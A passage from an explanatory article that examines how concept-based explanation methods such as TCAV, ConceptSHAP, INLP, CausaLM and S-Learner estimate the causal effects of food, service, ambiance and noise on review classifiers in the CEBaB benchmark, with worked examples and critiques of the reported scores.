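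|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference effect of food | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.05 | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Reference effect of service | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.15 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Food minus service, reference | +0.17 | +0.18 | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| Food minus service, method A | +1 | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Food minus service, method B | +0.13 | +0.12 | +0.02 | −0.15 | −0.12 |

Method A matches all five signs and scores 1 on order-faithfulness. Method B gets one wrong, for three stars, and scores 0.8. On L2, method B has errors of only 0.09 for food and 0.07 for service, while method A has errors of 5.28 and 3.72. Method A's L2 errors are large because its effects are in points, not probabilities, so order-faithfulness is the fair test for it.

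A weakness of the score is that it ignores how much the two reference effects differ. In the same example, Method B's only mistake is on a class where they differ by 0.10, but a mistake on a difference of 0.001 would have counted the same. The score also compares signed effects, so for four stars, food counts as lower than service (−0.37 versus −0.18) although food has the larger influence.

Toker and colleagues use a separate, global score to evaluate how a method ranks concepts by overall importance. For each concept change, they sum the absolute values of the CaCE over all classes, and then average these sums over all changes to the same concept. If the two effects in the table were averages over many texts, food would have an importance of 1.10 and service 0.60. The global score measures how well the method's ranking agrees with the ranking by these importance values.

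A ranking is often enough for checking what a single model relies on. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether gender matters more than experience in a hiring model. If it does, the model has a serious problem, whatever the exact figures are.

But a correct ranking with experience at the top doesn't show that the model is unbiased. Gender could come second whether it changes the probability of an interview by 0.001 or by 0.15. Choosing the less biased of two hiring models also requires the sizes of the effects, because order-faithfulness compares concept changes within one model and allows a method to use a different scale for each model. Telling an applicant how much a different employment history would have changed the outcome requires the size of an individual effect.

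## How do the tested methods turn a concept into an effect estimate?

The methods in CEBaB's first comparison had to estimate the effect of a change without access to the text an editor had written. In the earlier example, the food label of the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" changes from positive to negative. Suppose the explained model gives the original review probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.20 for one to five stars, and the editor's version with the terrible lobster shifts them by (+0.20, +0.30, +0.05, −0.37, −0.18). Each method has to return five numbers as close as possible to this reference effect.

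Abraham and colleagues compared their Approx baseline with six published methods. The formulas below are slightly simplified from their paper. The numbers for the lobster review are invented to illustrate what each method computes, so they are not evidence of its accuracy.

### Using only the model's outputs

The Approx baseline replaces the missing text with a review that another diner actually wrote. For the lobster review, it needs an original review with negative food, positive ambiance, negative service and unknown noise, such as "Lovely room, but the pasta was cold and nobody refilled our water." If x″ is that review, then

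Approx = f(x″) − f(x)

If the model returns (0.35, 0.40, 0.15, 0.07, 0.03) for the pasta review, the estimate is (+0.30, +0.30, −0.05, −0.38, −0.17).

When several reviews fit, Approx picks one at random, so a second draw could give a noticeably different estimate. Approx also matches reviews only on the four labels. The pasta diner may have been much angrier about the service than the lobster diner, but both reviews would still be labeled negative for service. Reviews with terrible food may well be harsher about everything else too, in which case the error would not average out over many reviews.

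Approx needs the labels of the lobster review to find a matching review. Abraham and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict these labels rather than using the crowdworkers' labels. It reads a review followed by the name of a concept and returns positive, negative or unknown. BERT scored 0.87 out of 1 on this task. If the classifier misses the complaint about the rude waiter, Approx will look for a review that doesn't mention the service, and its estimate will mix the effect of bad food with the effect of leaving out that complaint.

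CONEXP, short for conditional expectation, is the comparison of group averages from the restaurant example with 100 reviews:

CONEXP = (average of f over texts with negative food) − (average of f over texts with positive food)

Suppose the model's average output is (0.35, 0.33, 0.20, 0.09, 0.03) on reviews with negative food and (0.05, 0.12, 0.25, 0.33, 0.25) on reviews with positive food. The estimated effect of changing food from positive to negative is the difference, (+0.30, +0.21, −0.05, −0.24, −0.22). Goyal and colleagues used this comparison as a baseline for average effects, and Abraham and colleagues applied it unchanged to single reviews. Every review with good food therefore gets the same estimate, even if it already has one star because of the service.

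CONEXP can produce impossible probabilities. The model gives the lobster review a 0.20 probability of five stars, and CONEXP would lower it by 0.22, to −0.02. The confounding of food with service described earlier also affects CONEXP's estimates.

S-Learner comes from research on treatment effects, where its purpose is to estimate the average effect among cases that share the same characteristics. In CEBaB, the characteristics are the four concept labels. Abraham and colleagues run the explained model on many labelled reviews and train a logistic regression r to predict the model's output from the labels alone. The regression never sees the words of a review. The estimate is the difference between two of its predictions:

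S-Learner = r(food −, ambiance +, service −, noise unknown) − r(food +, ambiance +, service −, noise unknown)

When a label changes, a logistic regression multiplies the probability of each star rating by a fixed factor, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose it predicts (0.04, 0.11, 0.30, 0.37, 0.18) for the lobster review's labels, and changing food from positive to negative multiplies the five probabilities by 5, 3, 1, 0.3 and 0.1. The products are 0.20, 0.33, 0.30, 0.111 and 0.018, which add up to 0.959. Dividing by that sum gives (0.21, 0.34, 0.31, 0.12, 0.02). Subtracting the original probabilities gives the estimate, (+0.17, +0.23, +0.01, −0.25, −0.16).

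The estimate depends on the other labels because of the rescaling. If a review also had good service and the regression predicted (0.01, 0.02, 0.10, 0.37, 0.50), the same five factors would lower the probability of five stars from 0.50 to 0.13, a fall of 0.37 compared with 0.16 for the lobster review. But two reviews with the same four labels always get the same estimate, and four concepts with three values each allow only 81 combinations. The fixed factors also prevent the regression from representing some behaviour, such as a model ignoring the service whenever the food is bad, because the factor for service would have to change with the food.

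S-Learner handles confounding between labelled concepts well. In the example with 100 reviews, where the classifier responded only to service, a regression on both labels accounts for service, so its estimate for food will be close to zero.

Abraham and colleagues classify S-Learner as controlling for confounders and Approx as not doing so. This distinction seems too strict. In the same example, Approx would compare a review with good food and good service to one with bad food and good service, and would also return zero. Neither method can adjust for anything outside the four labels, such as the price. S-Learner is less noisy, though, because its regression uses all the labelled reviews, while Approx uses only one.

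### Moving along a concept direction

The other four methods use the model's internal representation of the text, φ(x). This is a long list of numbers that a text classifier computes before it returns probabilities. The last part of the network, the classification head N, turns these numbers into probabilities, so f(x) = N(φ(x)). The list is also a point in a space with many dimensions, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space.

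Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, to measure such things as how much stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. They collect pictures with stripes and random other pictures, run the network on both, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of internal representations. The vector v perpendicular to the boundary points towards "striped". For a picture x and a class k, the sensitivity to the concept is

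S = ∇h_k(φ(x)) · v

where h_k is the network's raw score for class k, before the network converts its scores into probabilities, and ∇ is the gradient. S is the rate at which the score rises when the representation moves a tiny distance along v.

The original TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which S is positive. *α-TCAV* (2026) explains that a value near 1 indicates a mostly positive influence, near 0.5 a neutral one, and near 0 a mostly negative one. A concept that raised the zebra score by a negligible amount in every picture would have a TCAV score of 1.

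Such a share can't serve as an estimate for one review, so Abraham and colleagues used S itself, once for each star rating, citing Kim and colleagues' remark that a metric could also consider the size of the sensitivities. Because sensitivities of raw scores are on a different scale from changes in probability, they then applied the tanh function, which maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. If the sensitivities for the lobster review were (−0.4, −0.2, +0.1, +0.5, +0.3), the estimate would be (−0.38, −0.20, +0.10, +0.46, +0.29).

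These five numbers fall in the same range as probability changes, but they add up to 0.27. The changes in a true effect always add up to zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the change. The sensitivity is also a rate per unit of distance, and the formula doesn't measure how far the representation would move if the lobster became terrible.

The more serious problem is the direction of the vector v. Abraham and colleagues trained the linear classifier for food to separate reviews that express an opinion of the food, positive or negative, from reviews that don't mention it. This means v points towards "has an opinion of the food". Positive and negative reviews of the food are on the same side of the boundary, so a step along v doesn't correspond to changing one into the other. TCAV also doesn't take the new value as an input, so the lobster review gets the same five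 numbers whether the value for food changes to negative or unknown.

The same vector also can't be right for both directions of a change, because making the terrible lobster excellent has the opposite reference effect from making the excellent lobster terrible. If the sensitivities are similar at the two texts, the cosine distance averages about 1 over the two directions, which is no better than a random guess.

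Kim and colleagues describe a variant, relative TCAV, that would suit this task better. Its linear classifier separates two concepts, such as dotted and striped textures. If it were trained on reviews describing good food and reviews describing bad food, it would give a vector from one to the other. The sign of this vector could be set to match the direction of the change. The adapted version in CEBaB doesn't use relative TCAV.

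Other work raises doubts about TCAV that would also apply to the variant. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that TCAV's straight-line approximation can't quantify sensitivity for a single image, though CEBaB uses it that way for single texts. The paper proposes moving the representation a finite distance along the vector and running the rest of the network on the result. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) warns that vectors from support vector machines, the kind of linear classifier that Abraham and colleagues used, may produce arbitrary TCAV scores. Such a classifier looks for the direction that best separates two groups, which can differ from the direction the representation moves when the concept changes. In a controlled experiment with bird images, these vectors wrongly gave the wing concept a negative overall influence on one network.

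*Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that vectors for different concepts can also become entangled. If good food usually comes with good service, a vector for one will partly point towards the other. This may be why TCAV gave colour a high score in Goyal and colleagues' experiment with coloured bars, even when the network ignored colour.

### Sharing out a prediction

TCAV scores each concept separately, so it is poorly suited to concepts that act only in combination. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a model whose answer depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. Each concept is essential, but TCAV might miss it because the direction of its effect depends on how many others are present. The paper's method, ConceptSHAP, considers concepts in groups.

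It starts from a completeness score η(S) for a set of concepts S, which measures how much of the model's accuracy survives if only those concepts are available. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing and 1 to the model's full accuracy. ConceptSHAP then divides the score among the concepts with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players:

ConceptSHAP(C) = Σ_S [ (m − |S| − 1)! × |S|! / m! ] × [ η(S ∪ {C}) − η(S) ]

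Here m is the number of concepts, |S| is the size of the set S, and the sum runs over all sets that leave out C. The last bracket is the gain from adding C to S. With four concepts, eight sets leave out food: the empty set, three with one concept, three with two, and one with three. The factorials give each of the four set sizes a total weight of 1/4, so the formula averages the gain from adding food within each size, then averages those four results.

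Yeh and colleagues built ConceptSHAP to measure importance over a whole dataset, using concept directions that an algorithm had discovered. In film reviews, one of these directions lay close to passages containing "worst", "awful" and "waste". Abraham and colleagues instead used the TCAV vectors for food, service, ambiance and noise, and they replaced accuracy in the completeness score η with the five class probabilities for one review.

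In the adapted version, the method first measures how far the review's representation extends along each concept vector in S, which gives one number per concept. A small neural network is trained to rebuild the full representation from those numbers, and the explained model's classification head turns the rebuilt representation into probabilities. For the lobster review, adding food might raise the probability of four stars by 0.08 when no other concept is available, by 0.06 on average with one other concept, by 0.03 with two, and by 0.03 with all three. Food's share for four stars is then (0.08 + 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.03) / 4 = 0.05. Repeating the calculation for the other ratings might give (−0.04, −0.06, +0.02, +0.05, +0.03) for one to five stars.

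The adapted ConceptSHAP describes what the food remark contributes to the current prediction, given that the review praises the lobster. It doesn't describe what would happen if the praise turned into a complaint, because the formula doesn't include the new value. So, like TCAV, it returns the same numbers for every change to the food.

ConceptSHAP also gives credit for information the model doesn't use. The earlier classifier returns 0.9 for good service and 0.1 for bad service and ignores the food. For a review with good food and good service, the best prediction with no concepts available is the overall average, 0.50. With only the food available, it's 0.74, because good food usually comes with good service. With the service available, it's 0.9, whether or not the food is also available. If the rebuilding network achieves these predictions, food's share is half of 0.74 − 0.50 plus half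 of 0.9 − 0.9, which is 0.12. Service gets 0.28. The shares correctly add up to 0.40, but the true effect of food is zero.

Abraham and colleagues report that the four concepts together had a completeness above 0.9 for every model they tested, which means the four numbers are enough to recover most of the predictions. This doesn't show that each direction represents its own concept, since four directions that all followed the general tone of the review could recover the predictions equally well.

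### Removing a concept

INLP (iterative nullspace projection) and CausaLM approach the missing text from another side. They try to produce the internal representation that the review would have had if it didn't express the concept. If φ⁻(x) is the representation without food, the estimate is

N′(φ⁻(x)) − N(φ(x))

where N is the explained model's classification head and N′ is a head trained on representations without the concept.

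Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, designed INLP to make classifiers fairer, for example by hiding a person's gender from a system that makes decisions about them. The first step is to train a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the representation. The second is to delete whatever that classifier relied on. If w is the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1, the new representation is

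φ − (φ · w) w

If a representation has three numbers, φ = (2, 1, 3), and w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then φ · w = 2, and the result is (2, 1, 3) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3). The dot product of this new vector with w is 0, so the new vector gives the first classifier no information.

Another linear classifier may still find traces of the concept in what remains, so INLP trains a second one and deletes its direction too. If the second direction is (0.8, −0.6, 0), the representation becomes (0, 0, 3). INLP repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Each new direction is at a right angle to all the earlier ones, and for a concept with two values each round removes one dimension. Abraham and colleagues ran ten rounds for each concept, though the linear classifiers had already fallen to chance accuracy after four or five.

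INLP's extra rounds may do some damage to the representation. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection hides a concept from linear classifiers about as well as INLP does and disturbs the rest of the representation less.

INLP removes only the information a linear classifier can use. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent single words. A linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. A text classifier with a nonlinear head may therefore still respond to food after INLP has supposedly removed it, which would make the estimated effect too small.

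What the projection removes also depends on which distinction the linear classifiers learn. Abraham and colleagues describe them as detecting whether the concept is present in the representation. If so, the projection may leave in place the direction that separates praise of the food from complaints about it.

Feder and colleagues' CausaLM removes the concept through training. It further trains a second copy of the classifier's underlying language model on two tasks at once. In the adversarial task, a small added classifier learns to predict the food label from the representation, while the language model learns to make this as hard as possible. In the control task, another added classifier learns to predict a concept that usually occurs with food, such as service, and the language model learns to make this easy. The first task should remove information about food from the representation,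 and the second should preserve information about service. A new classification head then learns to predict star ratings from the altered representations.

CausaLM's main advantage over INLP is its control task, which helps preserve a correlated concept while another is removed. A linear classifier that predicts food may rely on signs of good service when the two go together, and INLP then removes some of the information about service along with the information about food. Abraham and colleagues followed the original work in controlling for only the most correlated concept, so the control task doesn't protect ambiance and noise.

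CausaLM also originally estimated average effects, by taking the difference between the two outputs for each text and averaging over the dataset. Abraham and colleagues removed the averaging and used the difference for each review. This is a smaller change than those to TCAV and ConceptSHAP, because Feder and colleagues had already noted that CausaLM could compare predictions for each test example.

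INLP might change the model's output on the lobster review to (0.08, 0.15, 0.27, 0.35, 0.15), an estimate of (+0.03, +0.05, +0.07, −0.10, −0.05). CausaLM might change it to (0.10, 0.19, 0.26, 0.32, 0.13), an estimate of (+0.05, +0.09, +0.06, −0.13, −0.07). Both estimates are for the change to "Excellent decor, but rude waiter", where the food is unknown. Neither method can represent a complaint about the lobster, because both only delete the praise. Human readers lowered their ratings far more when praise for the food turned into a complaint than when it disappeared.

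Changes that start from unknown are also a problem. The lobster review doesn't mention noise, so there is nothing about noise to remove, and both methods should return roughly zero for the change to a noisy room. Across CEBaB, about 39% of the edit pairs are between positive and negative. If each pair counts once in each direction, only about 30% of the changes end in unknown, the only case the two methods can express.

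Retraining the last layer is useful in Ravfogel and colleagues' fairness application, where the classifier has to perform well without the protected information, but in an explanation the new head N′ also changes what the estimate measures. A head that learns to predict ratings without the food information may rely more on the waiter. The estimate then reflects how a model behaves after adapting to the missing information, which the explained model's head has not done. With CausaLM, the underlying language model is different too.

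Training against an adversary is also unreliable. Ravfogel and colleagues call such methods notoriously hard to train and cite earlier work in which new classifiers could often recover information that the training seemed to have removed.

### What each method needs

The methods differ in what they require almost as much as in how they calculate effects. In the table, the column on the new value follows from the formulas above, and the other columns give Abraham and colleagues' classification.

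| Method | Access to the explained model | Labels for the review at test time | Estimate depends on the new value | Control for confounders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | Outputs only | All four concepts, predicted | Yes | No |
| CONEXP | Outputs only | Old and new value of the changed concept | Yes | No |
| S-Learner | Outputs only | All four concepts, predicted | Yes | Yes |
| TCAV | Weights | None | No | No |
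| ConceptSHAP | Weights | None | No | No |
| INLP | Weights | None | No | No |
| CausaLM | Training procedure | None | No | Yes, one concept |

Abraham and colleagues call all of these methods model-agnostic because each one keeps the explanation separate from the model. But only Approx, CONEXP and S-Learner work when a company offers its model through an interface that returns nothing but probabilities. TCAV needs gradients, INLP and ConceptSHAP need the internal representation and the head, and CausaLM needs the classifier's training data and a new round of training for each concept.

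The entry "none" for labels applies only at test time. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM all need texts with concept labels to train their linear classifiers or their adversary. After training, they can explain a new review without a label for whether it praises the food.

That convenience is a disadvantage in this comparison, because a method with neither the old nor the new value of a concept can't predict which way the output should move. Approx, CONEXP and S-Learner have both values, so part of any advantage they show on CEBaB will come from the inputs that Abraham and colleagues gave them. But someone who asks what would have happened if the food had been bad has already specified the new value, so a method that can't use it doesn't estimate the effect they asked about.

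## Which methods estimated the effects well on CEBaB?

Abraham and colleagues compared the methods on four classifiers that were common in 2022: BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT), GPT-2 (a text generator OpenAI released in 2019) and an LSTM. They trained each one on the exclusive set to predict two, three or five classes, and repeated every run with five random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. This gave 60 classifiers, each with its own reference effects. On the rating task with five classes, BERT and RoBERTa both scored 0.70, and GPT-2 scored 0.65, between BERT and the LSTM. With two classes, all four scored at least 0.94.

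### What BERT had learned

For changes from negative to positive, the four concepts rank in the same order by their average effects on BERT as by their average effects on readers' ratings. The table also shows the effects, in stars, of changes that remove an opinion.

| Concept | Negative to positive: BERT | Readers | Negative to unknown: BERT | Readers | Positive to unknown: BERT | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
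| Food | +1.90 | +1.84 | +1.00 | +1.37 | −0.82 | −1.02 |
| Service | +1.42 | +0.98 | +0.89 | +0.91 | −0.45 | −0.53 |
| Ambiance | +1.27 | +0.93 | +0.79 | +0.91 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | +0.75 | +0.72 | +0.44 | +0.48 | −0.23 | −0.47 |

Food also has the largest effect and noise the smallest when an opinion disappears, which supports Abraham and colleagues' conclusion that BERT captured the real-world effects. The sizes of the effects match less well. BERT's ratings change more than the readers' when an opinion goes from negative to positive, about 45% more for service, but they change by the same amount or less when an opinion disappears. Removing a complaint about the food raises BERT's rating by 1.00 stars and the readers' by 1.37. BERT's effects varied by at most 0.04 between seeds, so random variation in training doesn't explain the larger gaps.

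### The scores with five classes

These are the errors for BERT with five classes, averaged over the seeds. Lower is better.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
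| Random explainer | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that Approx, their own simple baseline, best captures both the direction and the size of the effects, and that the field needs better explanation methods. The table only partly supports the claim about Approx. Approx is clearly best on norm difference, but S-Learner is clearly best on L2. On cosine, INLP leads Approx by 0.02, which is less than INLP's variation between seeds, so the two are tied.

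Results are similar for the other classifiers. Across the 36 combinations of four models, three class counts and three distances, Approx is best or tied for best in 19 and S-Learner in 13, based on averages rounded to two decimals. Eleven of Approx's 19 are on norm difference. On L2 with five classes, S-Learner has the lowest error for all four models. INLP's good cosine score does not carry over to every model. It is 0.58 for RoBERTa, but 1.00 for GPT-2 with two, three and five classes, which is what random directions would give.

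Approx and S-Learner probably score differently because of how they make their estimates. Approx uses the model's output on one real review, so its estimates have realistic sizes but also reflect that review's peculiarities. S-Learner's regression predicts something close to an average for all reviews with the same labels. Averaging removes the noise but shrinks the estimates, which tends to improve the L2 score and worsen the norm difference score.

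### The scores with two classes

The two-class task gives Approx a much bigger lead. These are the errors for BERT again:

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| CONEXP | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| S-Learner | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| TCAV | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.76 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| CausaLM | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| INLP | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
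| Random explainer | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

In the two-class task, Approx's L2 is about a third of the random explainer's, compared with 86% in the five-class task. But its cosine distance is higher, at 0.75 rather than 0.61. With two classes, the cosine distance for each pair is either 0 or 2, so an average of 0.75 means Approx got the direction wrong for about three pairs in eight.

Both scores make sense if most edits barely change the classifier's output. BERT is very accurate on this task and probably very confident in most of its predictions. If a review complains about the food, the service and the noise, making the room quiet will barely change BERT's confidence that the review is negative. The reference effect is then tiny, and its sign is mostly chance. Approx will usually find another clearly negative review, so its estimate will also be tiny and will have the right sign half the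 time. The wrong signs add almost nothing to its L2 error but a lot to its cosine error.

CONEXP shows the opposite pattern, with the best cosine distance and a poor L2 distance. It gives every review the same average effect. If the predictions for a few reviews flip completely and most don't change, the average usually has the right sign but is too large for most reviews and too small for the few that flip.

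### Comparing the methods with an estimate of zero

The 2022 comparison doesn't include an explainer that always estimates zero effect, but TCAV may have come close to being one. For a zero estimate, the L2 distance equals the norm difference. For BERT with five classes, TCAV's L2 distance is 0.82 and its norm difference is 0.78, and the gap is similarly small for RoBERTa and GPT-2. Putting the BERT averages into the identity that links the three distances gives a length of about 0.82 for the reference effects and about 0.04 for the TCAV estimates. These lengths are inferred from averages, and Abraham and colleagues don't report how long the estimates were.

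If the inference is right, it also answers a question that they leave open. They note that TCAV does well on norm difference with two classes and badly with more, and call for further analysis. For BERT, the error rises from 0.30 with two classes to 0.55 with three and 0.78 with five. An estimate near zero would produce this rise without any change in TCAV, simply because the reference effects get longer. (They also write that TCAV is worse than random with three classes, but on their own figures it is slightly better than the random explainer for all four models.)

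CausaLM's results for the LSTM are even clearer. Its L2 and norm difference are both 0.76 with five classes and both 0.28 with two. With three classes they are 0.53 and 0.52, and this L2 is the lowest of any method in that comparison, even though CausaLM seems to have estimated that no concept has any effect.

TCAV can therefore serve as a rough stand-in for the missing zero explainer. The next table gives the five-class L2 errors for all four models. The last column shows a control from *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* that uses Approx's formula but picks a training review at random, regardless of its labels.

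| Model | Approx | S-Learner | TCAV | Random review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| LSTM | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

S-Learner beats TCAV for every model, by 6% to 12%. Approx is slightly better than TCAV for BERT and RoBERTa but worse for GPT-2 and the LSTM, and it is only a little better than choosing a review at random. With three classes, even S-Learner does no better than TCAV. Its L2 errors for the four models are 0.56, 0.57, 0.52 and 0.55, and TCAV's are 0.56, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.55. With two classes, Approx's L2 error is 34% to 39% lower than TCAV's, while S-Learner's is no lower than TCAV's for any model.

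On L2, the results are more negative than the headline finding. Most of the published methods failed to beat the baseline, and with three or five classes the baseline hardly improved on an estimate of zero. Noise in the human edits doesn't fully explain these results, because later methods that learned from edit pairs had much lower errors on the same test.

### Direction scores that need no concept

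The random review, picked with no regard for food or service, does badly on L2 but surprisingly well on cosine. It gave better directions than every explanation method in the original comparison. Its cosine distance is 0.53 for BERT, 0.53 for RoBERTa, 0.56 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for the LSTM, while the best results in that comparison were 0.59, 0.58, 0.59 and 0.64.

An extreme case shows why this can happen. Suppose the model is certain that the original review has four stars, the edited one has two, and a random third review has one.

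| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference effect | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Estimate from the random review | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The dot product of the two vectors is 1 and each has a length of √2, so the cosine distance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The vectors partly agree because both subtract the output on the original. Any edit will probably lower the probability of the class that the model favoured before, and a method can predict this without any information about the concept.

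Another control in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* gives stronger evidence for this. It estimates the effect by subtracting the explained model's output on the original from the output of a network with random weights. This network scored 0.08 on the rating task, yet the cosine distance of its estimates for BERT was 0.52.

A method that knows the model's output on the original text should therefore be compared with a cosine distance of about 0.5, because the random explainer's 1.00 is too easy to beat. Approx knows that output and still did worse, at 0.61. Its matched reviews probably resemble the original more than a random review does, so the difference in the model's output is more often tiny and its direction accidental. Matching on labels did help Approx estimate the size of effects. For BERT, its norm difference was 0.44, compared with 0.55 for a random review.

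### Did the methods fail for lack of labels?

Abraham and colleagues explain the ranking mainly by how much information each method uses about the review's labels and the direction of the change. Approx and S-Learner use the most and CONEXP uses less, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM use neither kind and score worse on direction. INLP is an exception, since it ties for the best cosine without using any of this information. They infer that INLP could improve further if it were extended to use the labels.

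Later experiments separate the benefit of knowing a review's labels from the benefit of avoiding confounding. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* includes an explainer that uses human edit pairs to compute the true average effect of each concept change on the model, and returns this average for every review. This explainer is similar to CONEXP but avoids its confounding.

| Explainer, BERT with five classes | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
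|---|---|---|---|
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Average effect on the model, from human edits | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Average effect on readers' ratings | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

Removing the confounding hardly helps, and the same is true for the other three models. S-Learner does better than CONEXP on all three distances, although it was not trained on edit pairs. Unlike CONEXP, its estimate depends on the rest of the review, and its advantage must come mostly from that. Confounding may still matter more on unedited reviews, where good food and good service are probably linked more strongly.

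The explainer in the third row doesn't use the model at all. It returns the average change in the readers' ratings and scores about the same as the model's own true averages, even though BERT reacts much more strongly to service than readers do. For methods that give the same answer for every review, CEBaB's main metric can barely distinguish a description of the model from a description of the readers.

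Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, tested S-Learner with fewer labels by withholding one or two of the four concepts, in every combination. For BERT, its L2 error was 1.10 with one concept missing and 1.29 with two. The error rose from 1.15 to 1.30 for RoBERTa, and from 0.90 to 0.95 for Llama 3, a much larger language model from Meta. These errors are on a different scale from those from 2022 (Approx has an L2 of 1.52 for BERT), so they can only be compared within the same table. The trend fits the idea that labels matter. But a missing label removes both some of the adjustment to the individual review and some of the control for confounding, and the experiment doesn't show which loss increased the error.

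### Does a method need to stay close to the model?

Abraham and colleagues also suggest that a close connection to the model being explained may account for success on CEBaB. INLP and Approx both use that model directly, whereas CausaLM trains a new one.

The scores are evidence against a general rule that methods more closely connected to the explained model estimate effects better. S-Learner, which replaces the explained model with a regression on four labels, has the best L2 with five classes. TCAV takes its gradients directly from the explained model but scores about the same as an estimate of zero. ConceptSHAP passes its rebuilt representations through the model's own classification head but has the worst L2 for BERT. A close connection may still help among methods that delete a concept, but we can't tell from only two such methods, which also differ in how they delete it.

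### Did the comparison misuse the methods?

The remaining explanation is that the comparison required estimates of individual effects, which most of these methods, including TCAV, ConceptSHAP and INLP, were not designed to give. Abraham and colleagues describe openly how they adapted the methods, and their focus on individual effects is a reason for doing so. A method that can't explain an individual output is of limited use to most people, whatever its original purpose.

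Still, some of the failures seem to come from the adaptation. ConceptSHAP's cosine distance for BERT is 1.11 with five classes and about 1.2 with two or three, so its estimates point the wrong way more often than chance would. A plausible reason is that ConceptSHAP returns what a concept contributes to the current prediction, while CEBaB measures what happens when that contribution is removed or reversed. If praise for the food supports a prediction of four stars, ConceptSHAP's number for four stars is positive and the reference effect is negative. Flipping every sign would change the five-class distance from 1.11 to 0.89 and the three-class distance from 1.21 to 0.79, close to CausaLM's 0.76. The sign can't explain all of the error, though, because ConceptSHAP's cosine distance for GPT-2 and the LSTM is about 1.00 either way, and its L2 for BERT would stay well above 0.82 even with the signs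 reversed.

The dispute over INLP is whether deleting a concept this way isolates it at all. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, INLP's first projection removes the feature that the model needs for its main task and leaves the targeted concept untouched. On CEBaB, this would mean deleting the general tone of a review when the target was the food. The prediction would then move away from its current class, and the random reviews show that this is enough for a cosine distance near 0.5. INLP could therefore score 0.59 whether or not it removed the food concept.

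*LEACE* (2023), which introduces a rival erasure method, raises a related concern that INLP may damage the representation. In an experiment on parts of speech, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully hiding the concept, and the paper reports that the resulting change in behaviour is hard to attribute to the concept. This is probably less of a problem on CEBaB, where ten rounds on a concept with so few values remove far fewer dimensions.

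*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tested whether it matters how INLP is used. It kept the projections that INLP and LEACE find but replaced erasure with a different intervention on the representation. On CEBaB, this reduced INLP's errors in the size of effects but not in their direction, and LEACE's errors in direction but not in size. The modified versions occasionally beat the other methods. So INLP's poor performance was at least partly due to how the comparison used its projections, though the gains were too uneven to make either method a reliable estimator.

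The published scores pool all concept changes, so they don't show how much of the failure is due to misuse. Separate scores for the roughly 30% of changes that remove an opinion would show whether INLP and CausaLM estimate effects well for the one kind of change they can represent. Scores for average effects, which CausaLM was originally designed to estimate, would also help.

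## Do methods that learn from or write counterfactuals do better?

None of the methods in the 2022 comparison learned from texts paired with their edited versions, and none could write an edited text. Some later methods learn from pairs of texts how the explained model's output changes with a concept, and others have a language model write the edited text and run the explained model on it. Both approaches have much lower errors on CEBaB. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from having seen, or imitated, the kind of edit that CEBaB uses as ground truth.

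### A second model that predicts the change

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* trains a second classifier, the proxy, to return the same probabilities as the explained model when given an ordinary review. Given a review and a concept change, the proxy is also trained to return the probabilities that the explained model would give to the changed text. Each proxy starts as an exact copy of the explained model, and training changes only the proxy.

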